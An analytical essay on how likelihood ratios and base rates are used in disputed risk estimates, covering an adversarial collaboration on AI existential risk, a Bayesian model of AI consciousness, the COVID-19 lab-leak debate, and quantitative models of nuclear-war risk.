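Knowing what would change one person's mind doesn't show what would bring two people closer to agreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

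The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They discussed the question online and in moderated calls and could summarise each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly changed. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI, not because of their opponents' arguments.

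Participants and staff proposed about 250 questions that might explain the gap, and the participants forecast the answers to the most promising ones. Rosenberg and colleagues score each question by how much two opponents should expect their disagreement to change once they know the answer. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median pair should expect the answer to narrow their gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

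Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already averages out to 0.1%. The two groups also gave weight to different evidence. If at least three of five named alignment researchers (specialists in making AI systems do what people intend) halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, but the median sceptic would not change theirs. Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release.

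The question that mattered most to each participant scored somewhat higher, with a median of 5.3% of the maximum among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics. Even a score of about 5% can reflect a large change in an estimate. For example, a question scores about that much if a concerned participant whose estimate is 25% sees a one-in-five chance of an answer that would lower it to 6%. However, these medians are probably too high, for the same reason that the top risk on a ranked list is. Each participant's top score is the highest of more than 30, and most of those scores come from forecasts that took no more than ten minutes.

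All the scores also rely on people's predictions of how they would react to news, and many of the questions run until 2030 or later. Metaculus opened ten questions from the interview project to the public in August 2024 (*Conditional Trees*, 2024), which will allow some comparison as the answers come in. Rosenberg's journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) returned to the subject with a less hopeful subtitle, "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

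Different questions matter when a decision depends on whether the risk exceeds a threshold. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 5%. The METR question would not change that decision for the median member of either group, because the sceptic would go up to 1% at most and the concerned participant would stay above 20%. Only one question in the project would move either group's median across the threshold. That question is whether most people who have thought carefully about alignment will agree by 2030 that somebody has solved it in principle. A yes would lower the concerned group's median to 2%, but that group gave a yes only a 5% chance.

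If the threshold were 0.05%, both groups would already support the precaution, so resolving their disagreement would not change the decision. Some sceptics took a similar view of their disagreement with the concerned group. One argued that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance, since both are far too high.

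## Two models with published likelihood ratios: AI consciousness and the origin of COVID-19

Few people have published likelihood ratios for questions that nobody can settle by counting cases. One team did so to estimate whether AI systems are conscious, and chose all the ratios itself. People on opposite sides of the debate over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory have published rival calculations that give ratios for the same evidence.

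### How the Digital Consciousness Model works

The research organisation Rethink Priorities published its Digital Consciousness Model in January 2026. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) defines a conscious system as one that has subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. Because experts disagree about what produces consciousness, the model makes a separate calculation for each of 13 "stances". Some stances are scientific theories, such as Global Workspace Theory, which links consciousness to a central store that broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes. Others are looser, such as the Person-like stance, which counts it as evidence of consciousness if dealing with the system feels like dealing with a person.

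Evidence enters the model at its lowest level through 206 indicators, such as whether a system is made of carbon compounds and how well it solves the visual puzzles in a test called ARC. The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, such as intelligence or biological similarity, usually through one of 70 subfeatures. The features are evidence for or against consciousness, and the strength of the evidence depends on the stance only at this last step.

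Outside experts estimated the probability that language models and chickens have each indicator. The researchers, not these experts, chose the likelihood ratios, after reading the literature and consulting specialists. In each run, the computer uses the experts' probabilities to set each indicator as present or absent, so an indicator with a probability of 80% is present in about 80% of the runs. It then calculates the probability of consciousness under each stance, starting from a prior of 1/6.

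### From words to ratios

The researchers rated each piece of evidence in words, on two nine-point scales. "Support" is an ordinary likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common a feature is among conscious systems than among others. "Demandingness" is the odds that a system without consciousness lacks the feature. Both scales assign 1.5 to weak, 3 to moderate, 8 to strong and 50 to overwhelming. Neutral is 1, and ratings in the opposite direction take the reciprocals. A strongly demanding feature, with odds of 8 to 1, therefore occurs in 1 of every 9 non-conscious systems.

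The two scales can contradict each other. If half of all non-conscious systems have a feature, its demandingness is neutral, and a support of 50 would require 2,500% of conscious systems to have it. The model avoids such results by combining the two values. Let S be the support, D the demandingness and a an extra factor, which is 8 for overwhelmingly demanding features, 3 for strongly demanding ones, 1.5 for moderately demanding ones and 1 for the rest. For a supporting feature F with a demandingness of at least 1, and with C for consciousness, the steps reduce to

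P(F | not-C) = 1 / (1 + D) and P(F | C) = aS / (aS + D).

Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio if the feature is present:

LR = aS(1 + D) / (aS + D).

Shiller and colleagues define support as a ratio of probabilities, but their procedure applies it to the odds of the feature. This keeps every probability below 100% and prevents the ratio from exceeding 1 + D. The table gives some of the published ratios.

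| Support | Demandingness | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming (50) | Overwhelming (50) | 45 | 0.1 |
| Overwhelming (50) | Strong (8) | 8.5 | 0.06 |
| Overwhelming (50) | Neutral (1) | 2 | 0.04 |
| Strong (8) | Strong (8) | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Moderate (3) | Overwhelming (50) | 16.5 | 0.69 |
| Weak (1.5) | Overwhelming (50) | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Weak (1.5) | Weak (1.5) | 1.2 | 0.88 |

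The verbal labels are a poor guide to the likelihood ratios. "Overwhelming support" can mean a ratio of 45 or of 2. "Weak support" from an overwhelmingly demanding feature has a ratio of 9.8, which makes it stronger evidence than "strong support" from a strongly demanding one. Without the extra factor, that 9.8 would be 1.5, and researchers who chose the word "weak" probably didn't mean a ratio as high as 9.8. A feature with no support has a ratio of 1 however demanding it is, so moving an overwhelmingly demanding feature one step, from no support to weak support, raises the ratio for its presence almost tenfold. Shiller and colleagues justify the factor by the intuition that highly diagnostic features should weigh more, but the formula already gives rarer features a higher maximum ratio.

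### The results

The team applied the model to humans, chickens, 2024 language models (such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but not the later reasoning models) and ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s. The probabilities in the table start from the prior of 1/6. For the overall figures, the team weighted each stance by how plausible a group of experts found it.

| System | Overall ratio | Overall probability | Lowest stance | Highest stance |
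|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28 | 85% | 60%, Recurrent Processing (pure) | 96%, Biological Analogy |
| Chickens | 4.6 | 49% | 20%, Higher-Order Thought | 82%, Embodied Agency |
| 2024 language models | 0.43 | 8% | 2%, Biological Analogy and Field Mechanisms | 57%, Cognitive Complexity |
| ELIZA | 0.05 | 0.6% | – | 3%, Recurrent Processing (pure) |

The evidence is therefore against consciousness in the language models, but not strongly. A ratio of 0.43 divides the odds by about 2.3, which is a slightly smaller change than the tripling a ratio of 3 would produce. Four of the 13 stances raised the probability above 1/6.

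Shiller and colleagues do not endorse the probabilities, and say it would be a mistake to conclude that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious. They have more confidence in the comparisons between systems and in the direction and strength of the evidence. The figure for humans estimates how probable consciousness would be in an unfamiliar species if we knew only its indicators. It looks absurdly low only if we forget that the model leaves out what we know from our own experience, that humans are conscious.

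The stances disagree partly because of how they are defined. A stance that looks for biological features will score a computer program low, and one that looks for complex thinking will score it higher. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes its own Bayesian framework with several levels of theory, describes this as exactly the pattern its hierarchy predicts. This is a weak test of the hierarchy, because the paper appeared after the results and almost any sensible grouping of the theories would have produced the same pattern.

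### Why the overall ratio depends on the prior

The researchers calculated the overall ratios backwards from the overall probabilities, rather than using them as inputs to the model. For language models, the overall probability of 8% corresponds to odds of 0.087 and the prior of 1/6 to odds of 0.2, so the ratio is 0.087/0.2, or 0.43. For ELIZA, the published numbers don't quite agree, since a probability of 0.6% implies a ratio of 0.03 but the published ratio is 0.05.

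For a single stance, we can recover the likelihood ratio by dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds. If we first average the probabilities from several stances, the ratio we get depends on the prior. Suppose two stances have equal weight, and the same evidence has a ratio of 0.1 on one and 10 on the other. With a prior of 1/6, the odds of 0.2 become 0.02 and 2, or probabilities of 2.0% and 66.7%. These average 34.3%, which is odds of 0.52, and dividing by 0.2 gives an overall ratio of 2.6. With a prior of 1/2, the two probabilities are 9.1% and 90.9%, which average 50%, so the overall ratio is 1.

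| Prior | First stance | Second stance | Average | Overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.2% | 4.6% | 4.8 |
| 1/6 | 2.0% | 66.7% | 34.3% | 2.6 |
| 1/2 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 50% | 1 |
| 5/6 | 33.3% | 98.0% | 65.7% | 0.38 |
| 99% | 90.8% | 99.9% | 95.4% | 0.21 |

The evidence and both stances are the same in every row, but the overall ratio favours consciousness in the top row and counts against it in the bottom row. When the prior is very low, the average depends almost entirely on the stance that raises the probability, and the overall ratio approaches the arithmetic mean of the two stances' ratios, 5.05. When the prior is very high, only the stance that lowers the probability makes much difference, and the overall ratio approaches their harmonic mean, 0.2.

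The real stances differ about as much as the invented ones. For language models, the 57% on Cognitive Complexity implies a ratio of 6.6, and the 2% on Biological Analogy implies 0.1. The overall ratio for humans also changes with the prior. At a prior of 1/2, the model gives humans a 95% probability of being conscious, which implies a ratio of 19 instead of 28. Combining the model's evidence with a different prior therefore requires applying that prior to each stance separately and then averaging the results.

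Shiller and colleagues describe their overall result as a weighted average of the stances, but they report medians, and for language models the median and the average differ. One stance gives 57%, three more give over 1/6, and the other nine give about 2% or more, so a plain average of the 13 must be above 9%, which corresponds to a ratio above 0.5. The difference is small here, but someone who weighs expected harm needs the average, as with any skewed distribution.

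### What the tests showed

Shiller and colleagues repeated the calculation with average priors of 10%, 50% and 90%. The probabilities changed greatly, but the direction of the evidence and the order of the four systems mostly stayed the same. They treat this stability as a sign of robustness.

Much of that outcome was guaranteed, because within one stance the posterior odds are the prior odds times a fixed ratio. Changing the prior for every system together therefore cannot reverse the direction of the evidence or the order of the systems. The only reported exception is Recurrent Processing (pure), a stance in which the evidence for consciousness is processing that feeds back into itself. For language models, its evidence counted in favour of consciousness with one prior and against it with another. Both priors averaged 50% and differed only in how confident they were. The researchers suggest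 that the less confident prior responds more to evidence. But with only one system in the calculation, the probability before the evidence is 50% with either prior, so the reversal is more likely to be random variation in a stance where the evidence is nearly neutral.

The order of the systems also holds only if they all start from the same prior. With a prior of 1% for chickens and 50% for the language models, the published overall ratios give probabilities of about 4% for chickens and 30% for the language models.

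In a second test, the researchers simplified the nine-point scales by merging "overwhelming" with "strong" and "moderate" with "weak", then reran 11 of the stances. Every update kept its direction, but some shrank a lot. Under Global Workspace Theory, the probability of consciousness fell from about 80% to 40% for humans and from about 57% to 30% for chickens. The likelihood ratio for humans fell from 20 to 3.3.

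Shiller and colleagues conclude that the results are largely robust to the change, though they acknowledge that the simpler scale misses the more extreme ones. But each merger replaced the higher value with the lower, 50 with 8 and 3 with 1.5, so the change could only weaken the evidence and was unlikely to reverse any conclusion. A harder test would keep the nine categories and change their values independently, for example by setting "strong" to 4 or 20. The researchers list such tests as future work. So far, the direction of the evidence has held up under an easy test, but its strength on at least one leading theory depends heavily on the numbers assigned to a few adjectives.

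### Small samples and shared assumptions

Sixteen experts answered questions about language models, but only six covered every indicator. Two answered questions about chickens. The researchers answered for humans and ELIZA themselves because they considered those answers uncontroversial.

Thirteen experts rated the plausibility of the stances from 0 to 10 and disagreed widely. Three gave Biological Analogy a 9 and two gave it a 0. The average ratings became the weights. They range only from 1.7 to 5.9, which helps explain why weighting the stances equally also gave 8% for language models. An expert who fully accepted Biological Analogy would get 2%, and one who fully accepted Cognitive Complexity would get 57%. Calculating a separate result with each expert's weights would have shown this disagreement, which is lost in the average.

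The model also assumes that indicators are conditionally independent given the subfeature or feature they belong to. This risks double counting, but the subfeatures limit it, as grouping evidence under an intermediate variable generally does. Shiller and colleagues give the example of 20 tests of grammar and 2 tests of meaning. If both sets bore directly on linguistic ability, the grammar tests would outweigh the meaning tests. In the model, all 20 can at most establish that the system is good at grammar. Nothing similar limits double counting among features, and the model can't represent a theory on which two features count only in combination.

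Another assumption has the opposite effect. The simulation turns the experts' probabilities into definite answers by drawing each one separately. But related abilities tend to be present or absent together, so the true results should be more spread out than the simulated ones.

The experts' errors may also be correlated. For example, one indicator is whether a system consistently prefers some activities to others. Someone who thinks a program cannot be conscious may also deny that it prefers anything, and may let the same belief shape their answers to dozens of other questions. The researchers acknowledge this risk and plan to check whether experts' answers vary with their views on machine consciousness.

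Readers raised further objections in the comments on *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways* (arvomm, Clatterbuck and colleagues, 2026), the team's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. Vasco Grilo thought that priors from 10% to 90% understate how arbitrary the choice is, and proposed testing average priors from one in a million to 99.999%. With an overall ratio of 0.43, the first falls to about one in 2.3 million and the second to 99.998%, so the evidence hardly matters at such extremes. He also wanted the model to treat the weights of the stances as uncertain. The team replied that this would make very little difference, because equal weights and expert weights gave similar results. Grilo agreed about the average but expected a wider range, and the experts' ratings suggest he is right.

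Another commenter, OscarD, doubted that any current theory is good enough to justify moving far from the prior, and compared the exercise to "cargo cult science", which looks like science but lacks the substance. The team answered that the model could include this doubt as a separate stance that treats all evidence as very weak. If such a stance ignored the evidence completely and received half the total weight, the probability for language models would be the average of 8% and the prior of 16.7%, or 12.3%, and the overall likelihood ratio would rise from 0.43 to 0.70.

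Derek Shiller explained in the same discussion that the team chose the prior of 1/6 early, but would probably have reconsidered it if the results for humans, chickens and ELIZA had all been implausible. This is a reasonable way to build a model, but it makes the plausible results for those three weaker confirmation than they seem, because the team might have adjusted an unsuccessful version until its results were plausible.

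The model could make more use of the one case where the answer is known. Humans are conscious, so a stance that gives them a 96% probability of being conscious has predicted this better than one that gives them 60%. If those two stances started with equal weight, Bayes' theorem would change the weights to 62% and 38%. This would count against consciousness in language models, because the stance with 60% is one of the four that favour it. Shiller and colleagues agree that a low score for humans may be a reason to doubt a stance, but point out that the list may just lack good indicators for it.

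In August 2026 *The Economist* published an interactive article based on the same model and indicators, with updated data and a calibration process from a version the team has not yet published. Calibration addresses a weakness in the model, which is that nobody can check its answers against a set of systems known to be conscious or not conscious. Calibration will have to rely on the few cases that nearly everyone agrees about.

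### The debate about COVID-19

The arguments over COVID-19 show how far analysts can differ, which the consciousness model's results cannot show because one team chose every ratio. Rootclaim, a project founded by the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, applies Bayesian calculations to disputed public questions. It had concluded that the virus probably came from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on the outcome of a debate. Peter Miller took the bet and argued for zoonosis, a natural infection from animals.

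Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes three sessions, each with an hour and a half of argument from both sides and three hours of questions. The biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin replaced Wilf for the session on viral genetics. Two judges, one of them the applied mathematician Eric Stansifer, each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. In 2024 both decided in favour of zoonosis.

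Afterwards, a public spreadsheet listed the ratios of Miller, Wilf, the judges, Alexander and others side by side, with a blank column for readers' own. Ratios above 1 favour a laboratory origin, and ratios below 1 favour zoonosis.

Some of the largest differences concern the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the virus's spike protein that a human enzyme can cut, which helps the virus enter cells. It arose from an insertion of 12 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Wilf gave the insertion a ratio of 100 in favour of the laboratory, and three other analyses gave it 50, 25 and 20. Miller settled on 1 after the debate, arguing that laboratories had always added such sites by mutating existing nucleotides. He also said his argument would still succeed with Wilf's figure. To include both 1 and 100 in one 90% range, an analyst would need an estimate of 10 and an error factor of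 10, twice the largest error factor in the worked example.

### When different ratios mean the same thing

The spreadsheet's different ratios for the mere presence of a furin cleavage site may reflect different priors rather than another disagreement about the evidence. Miller gave it a ratio of 5 in favour of the laboratory, although he was arguing for zoonosis, while two of the other entries were 1. He had assumed a natural pandemic every 20 years. The judges' figure was closer to one every 100 years, because they counted only serious coronavirus pandemics. A furin cleavage site is one of the things that make a coronavirus pandemic serious, so their prior probably already allowed for it.

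With x for the yearly chance of a pandemic from a laboratory, the two calculations are

Miller: odds of a laboratory origin = x / (1/20) × 5 = 100x

Judges: odds of a laboratory origin = x / (1/100) × 1 = 100x.

They agree completely, and Miller chose the 5 for this reason. If someone replaced his ratio with 1 and kept his prior, the odds of a laboratory origin would be five times too low. Combining the judges' prior with his ratio would make the odds five times too high. Comparing analysts one item at a time is therefore reliable only if they put the same facts into the prior and consider the evidence in the same order.

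Grouping matters just as much for the early cases. Miller pointed out in the first session that the first officially confirmed patient was a vendor at a market in Wuhan, as were the next four, and half of the next 40. The whole pattern should get a single joint ratio because the cases are far from independent. One infected person can start an outbreak at a market whether the virus came from an animal there or from a laboratory elsewhere, and many of the later cases would then follow under either hypothesis. Doctors who looked for patients with links to the market would also find more of them in both scenarios. If an analyst instead treated the 25 market cases as independent and gave each a ratio of only 2 in favour of zoonosis, the product would be over 33 million.

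A later version of the spreadsheet has a column for dependence, where people enter how many earlier lines of evidence are correlated with the current one. This at least makes them consider dependence. But the count is the same whether the overlap is slight or complete, and it doesn't show whether the dependence weakens or strengthens the evidence.

### Extreme ratios

During the debate, Miller calculated odds of around 5 × 10²⁵ to 1 against a laboratory origin, but this was not a serious estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* calls his extreme odds "100% trolling", and Alexander takes the blame for presenting them misleadingly. Twenty-six independent items with a likelihood ratio of 10 each are enough to produce a figure of that size. One viewer objected that Miller had multiplied the probabilities of many details under one hypothesis without dividing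 by their probabilities under the other, which makes any detailed story look impossible.

Wilf nevertheless thinks that extreme numbers influenced the result. *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024) explains that Rootclaim tries to give the opposing hypothesis its best case, so it never assigned an extremely low probability to any evidence under zoonosis. Evidence for a laboratory origin therefore had a modest effect on Rootclaim's total, while evidence for zoonosis had an enormous effect on Miller's. Wilf claims that when the judges could not decide between the two sides, they ended up with something like an average, which favoured the side with the more extreme numbers.

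A simple example shows that the mechanism is real. Suppose two debaters on opposite sides each have one equally good piece of evidence. Each gives the other's evidence a ratio of 1. The cautious debater gives his own evidence a ratio of 10, and the bold one gives his a ratio of 10,000 in the other direction. A judge who takes the geometric mean for each item gets 3.2 for the cautious debater's side and 100 for the bold debater's, so the combined evidence favours the bold debater by about 32 to 1. If both had been cautious, the result would have been even.

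It is unclear whether the judges reasoned like this, since the account comes from the side that lost. It also applies only to the items the judges could not decide. Avoiding extreme ratios favours a side with many weak pieces of evidence over a side with one strong piece. If nobody may use a ratio above 10, a single item that deserves 1,000 counts as 10, while three independent items that deserve 5 each still count as 125 together.

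A better protection is to ask how an extreme ratio could be wrong. Suppose some evidence was certain to appear if the virus came from animals, and an analyst calculates that it had a chance of only 1 in 10,000 if it came from a laboratory. The ratio is 10,000 in favour of zoonosis. Now allow a 2% chance that the calculation rests on a mistake, and suppose that the evidence would then have had an even chance. Its probability under the laboratory hypothesis becomes

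0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0101,

and the ratio drops to 99. This is the same reasoning that Ord and colleagues applied to safety arguments about particle accelerators. It reduces extreme ratios on both sides according to how reliable each one is, and hardly changes moderate ones. The analyst still has to apply it to groups of related items, because a single mistaken assumption may lie behind several of them.

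### What happened after the verdict

The debate changed some minds. One viewer's probability of a laboratory origin fell from about 70% to between 1% and 5%, which is equivalent to updating on a likelihood ratio of between about 44 and 230 for zoonosis. On the forecasting site Manifold, the chance that the laboratory side would win the debate fell from about 50% to 6%. That market was about how two judges would vote, so its price is not a probability for the origin of the virus.

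The ratios remained in dispute. Wilf replied in *COVID origins debate* (April 2024) that Alexander seemed not to have had enough time to understand Rootclaim's analysis. Alexander summarised the reply and answered parts of it. Later, in *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Weissman went through Alexander's Bayesian argument line by line and then criticised his general method.

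## Baseline rates and multipliers in nuclear and AI-misuse estimates

The dispute over COVID-19 was about a single past event. Estimates of future nuclear war or of harm from misused AI usually start from a rate, such as crises per century or cyberattacks per year. The rate may come from records, but most of the probabilities and multipliers the analyst applies to it are judgments.

### From a Cuban crisis to nuclear war

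In March 2008 Martin Hellman, a professor at Stanford University, published what he believed was the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains the calculation to students. It covers only one route to war, a crisis over Cuba:

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could set off a crisis | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years |
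| The event leads to a major crisis | 1/3 | One of the three did, in 1962 |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | Recollections of Kennedy's advisers |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% | Hellman's judgment |

The product is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Over a 78-year lifetime, the risk is between 1.5% and one in three.

The number of potential crises doesn't affect the result. Three events in 50 years, one of which led to a crisis, amount to one crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. If historians found three more events in that period that could have led to a crisis but didn't, the rate of potential crises would double from 6% to 12% a year, the share that led to a crisis would halve from 1/3 to 1/6, and the product would still be 2%.

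One crisis in 50 years is also very little data. A 90% confidence interval for the annual rate runs from 0.1%, which would give a 5% chance of at least one crisis in that time, to 9.5%, which would give a 5% chance of no more than one. The upper end is more than 90 times the lower. For the two judged factors combined, the high value is only 25 times the low value. The historical rate is therefore more uncertain than the judgments, but Hellman's published range includes only the uncertainty in the judgments. He mentions that someone could also argue for a crisis rate of 1% or 4%.

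For the third factor, Hellman relied on people who were in the White House in 1962. Kennedy put the chance of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even", while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put it at about 1%. Hellman set Bundy's figure aside because the Americans did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to distrust a low estimate, but with 1% as the lower limit, the final range would start at 0.002% instead of 0.02%.

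It is also unclear what Kennedy meant by war. If he meant full-scale nuclear war, his estimate already includes the fourth step, and the range should be 0.2% to 1% a year. Hellman kept the factor for that step to avoid seeming alarmist.

A constant yearly rate is a simplification too. In a later chapter, Hellman estimates that the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence. He still uses a constant rate because nobody knows when the next such month will come. A constant rate works for a forecast over a century but not for next year. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, October 2022) compares the risk before the invasion of Ukraine to a game of Russian roulette with one pull of the trigger every 15 years, and the risk during the war to one pull a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that means about 1% a year before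 the invasion and 17% during the war.

### A war started by a false alarm

Hellman's calculation includes little about how a war would start. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models one mechanism in detail, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in what it believes is a counterattack.

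In the American system, when one type of sensor, such as a satellite, gives a warning, operators check it. If a second type, such as radar, confirms it, officers assess the threat and, if confident enough, brief the president. Barrett and colleagues assume that the Russian system works roughly the same way, and that in a crisis a warning from one type of sensor can be enough.

Their model is a fault tree. Each kind of false alarm arrives at a steady average rate and leads to war only if several safeguards fail. With xᵢ for the yearly rate of alarm type i and pᵢⱼ for the probability that safeguard j fails, the rate of wars and the probability of at least one in a year are

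x = Σᵢ (xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …) and P = 1 − e^(−x).

The main inputs come from very different kinds of evidence:

| Input | Values used | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US-Russia crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's count |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban crisis |
| Alarms from one type of sensor | 43 to 255 a year | US data, 1977–1983 |
| Alarms that a second type confirms | 0 or 2 a year | US data, 1977–1983 |
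| Average time to resolve an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier studies |
| Leaders launch in a calm period | 0 to 100%, average 1/3 | One case, in 1995 |
| Leaders launch in a crisis | 0 to 100%, average 1/2 | No cases |

The last two rows affect the estimate most and have the least evidence behind them. The article's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) explains that the only relevant case was in 1995, when Russia's warning system detected a Norwegian research rocket and the leadership decided not to respond. Barrett and colleagues start by treating every launch probability as equally likely, then apply Bayes' theorem. After n cases without a launch, the average probability is 1/(n + 2), so it is 1/2 with no cases and 1/3 with one. These numbers mostly reflect how little anyone knows. Someone who thought leaders in a calm period would launch in only one case in 100 would get a risk for such periods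 about 33 times lower than theirs.

Barrett and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations under each of two assumptions:

| Assumption | Mean per year | Median per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launch is possible at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| A launch is possible only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The median changes by a factor of three depending on whether the model's structure allows leaders to believe an alarm in calm times. Rowe and Beard quote a range of 0.001% to 7%, which combines the low end of the second row with the high end of the first, so it is wider than the 90% range under either assumption.

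Barrett and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each input and the result. The most influential inputs were the time leaders have to decide, the yearly number of confirmed alarms, whether the apparent attack comes from land or from a submarine, and the probability that leaders launch. The first and third are closely connected because the apparent launch site affects how long leaders have to decide. If an alarm takes y minutes to resolve on average, the probability that it is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y). With an average of 3.5 minutes, that probability is 1% after 16 minutes, a typical decision time for Russian leaders in a crisis if the missiles seem to come from American soil. It is 75% after one minute, the most time they would have if the missiles seemed to come from a nearby submarine.

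The probability of nuclear terrorism, which might also look like an attack by the other country, was one of the most uncertain inputs. Even a large mistake in estimating it hardly changes the total, because terrorism causes far fewer serious alarms in the model than ordinary errors do.

The 0.9% estimate is close to Hellman's overall judgment that deterrence fails at about 1% a year, but this is weak confirmation because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman. His figure also includes every cause of nuclear war, whereas the 0.9% includes only false alarms.

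The model is more useful for comparing precautions than for estimating the risk. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to decide, and the median would fall substantially whether a launch is possible at any time (from 0.9% to 0.3%) or only in a crisis (from 0.3% to 0.03%). The result for taking missiles off high alert half of the time is less informative. The risk halves if both countries do this, but that follows almost directly from the assumption that a country off alert won't respond to a false alarm.

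### What near misses can and cannot show

Records of near misses can inform the early steps of such a model. They show how often sensors give false warnings, how long operators take to resolve them and how often relations deteriorate into a crisis. They provide much less evidence about whether a leader would launch or whether a first nuclear explosion would lead to a full-scale war, because those situations have hardly ever arisen.

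A near miss also makes dangerous situations look more common, but because it ended without war, it makes each one look less dangerous. Suppose that there were 60 confirmed false alarms in 37 years and that officers never passed one on to the leaders. The yearly rate of false alarms is 60/37, and by the rule for events that have not yet happened, the probability that officers pass on the next one is 1/62. Multiplying these gives an estimated 2.6% a year for false alarms that reach the leaders. With half as many alarms, the estimate is almost the same, at 30/37 × 1/32, or 2.5%.

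Barrett and colleagues found a weaker version of this in their full model, where cutting the rate of false alarms reduced the risk less than proportionally. Multiplying the 2.6% by the average launch probability of 1/3 gives about 0.9% a year. That is close to the roughly 1% that comes from calm periods in the full model, although the simplified calculation uses little beyond the length of the record and two rules for missing data.

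The absence of war is also weak evidence. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above 8% a year. The chance of going 37 years without one would be 47% if the risk were 2% a year, and 96% if it were 0.1%. The likelihood ratio between these two risks is only about 2, which would change few firmly held opinions.

The records also have gaps. Andrew Bennett, in a chapter on case studies, expects lists of close calls to remain biased and incomplete because governments keep so much information secret. The false-alarm counts that Barrett and colleagues used end in 1983, and the American warning command has released no such figures since the mid-1980s. Bennett thinks a fuller list could help establish a lower bound on the risk. It would give a lower bound on the number of close calls, but someone would still have to judge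 how close each one came to war to get a lower bound on the risk of war.

In *A model for the probability of nuclear war*, Baum, De Neufville and Barrett (2018) extended the approach to the whole range of ways a nuclear war could begin. They did not give a probability, because that would have required more detailed analysis than one paper could provide.

### Forecasts since the invasion of Ukraine

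Forecasters have meanwhile given numbers for similar chains without modelling the machinery. In March 2022 Samotsvety (2022), a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London within a month. With three outside forecasters, its members arrived at

0.067% × 18% × 25% × 78% = 0.0024%, or 24 in a million.

The factors are the probabilities of nuclear warfare between NATO and Russia, of a strike on London if that happens, of failing to leave in time, and of dying in the explosion. The first factor corresponds to about 0.8% a year.

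Splitting the estimate into parts helped to locate a disagreement with a nuclear expert who reviewed it and put the risk about ten times higher. Samotsvety attributed a factor of three to the expert's doubts that people would get out in time, and another factor of 1.5 to 3 to how he had averaged older estimates collected by the researcher Luisa Rodríguez in 2019. Those estimates have an arithmetic mean of 0.38% a year and a geometric mean of 0.13%.

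Averaging had a larger effect on Samotsvety's own result. The estimate of 24 in a million leaves out the highest and lowest of eight forecasts. With all eight, the geometric mean drops to 3.1 in a million, about an eighth as high, because one forecaster put the risk at one in ten billion.

In October 2022 Samotsvety tried a different chain, in which Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, the nuclear conflict spreads and London is hit, with up to a year for each step:

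| Step | Lowest | Highest | Published | With all seven forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in Ukraine | 0.5% | 42% | 16% | 12% |
| Spread beyond Ukraine | 0.001% | 40% | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| Strike on London | 1% | 99.85% | 23% | 36% |
| Product | – | – | 0.36% | 0.16% |

The published figures again match the geometric mean of the odds without the two extremes. The last column uses the same method but includes every forecaster. Samotsvety noted that with so few forecasters, each one considerably affected the results.

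The group also compared the chain's result with a direct estimate. With up to a month for each step, the chain implied a 0.02% chance of London being hit. Asked directly about October alone, the forecasters said 0.066%, over three times as much for a shorter period. Some of the difference may come from routes the chain leaves out. One forecaster thought most of the danger came from accidental launches after false alarms, which would not require Russia to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine first. The rest would be inconsistency in the forecasters' answers, and the published averages don't show how much there was.

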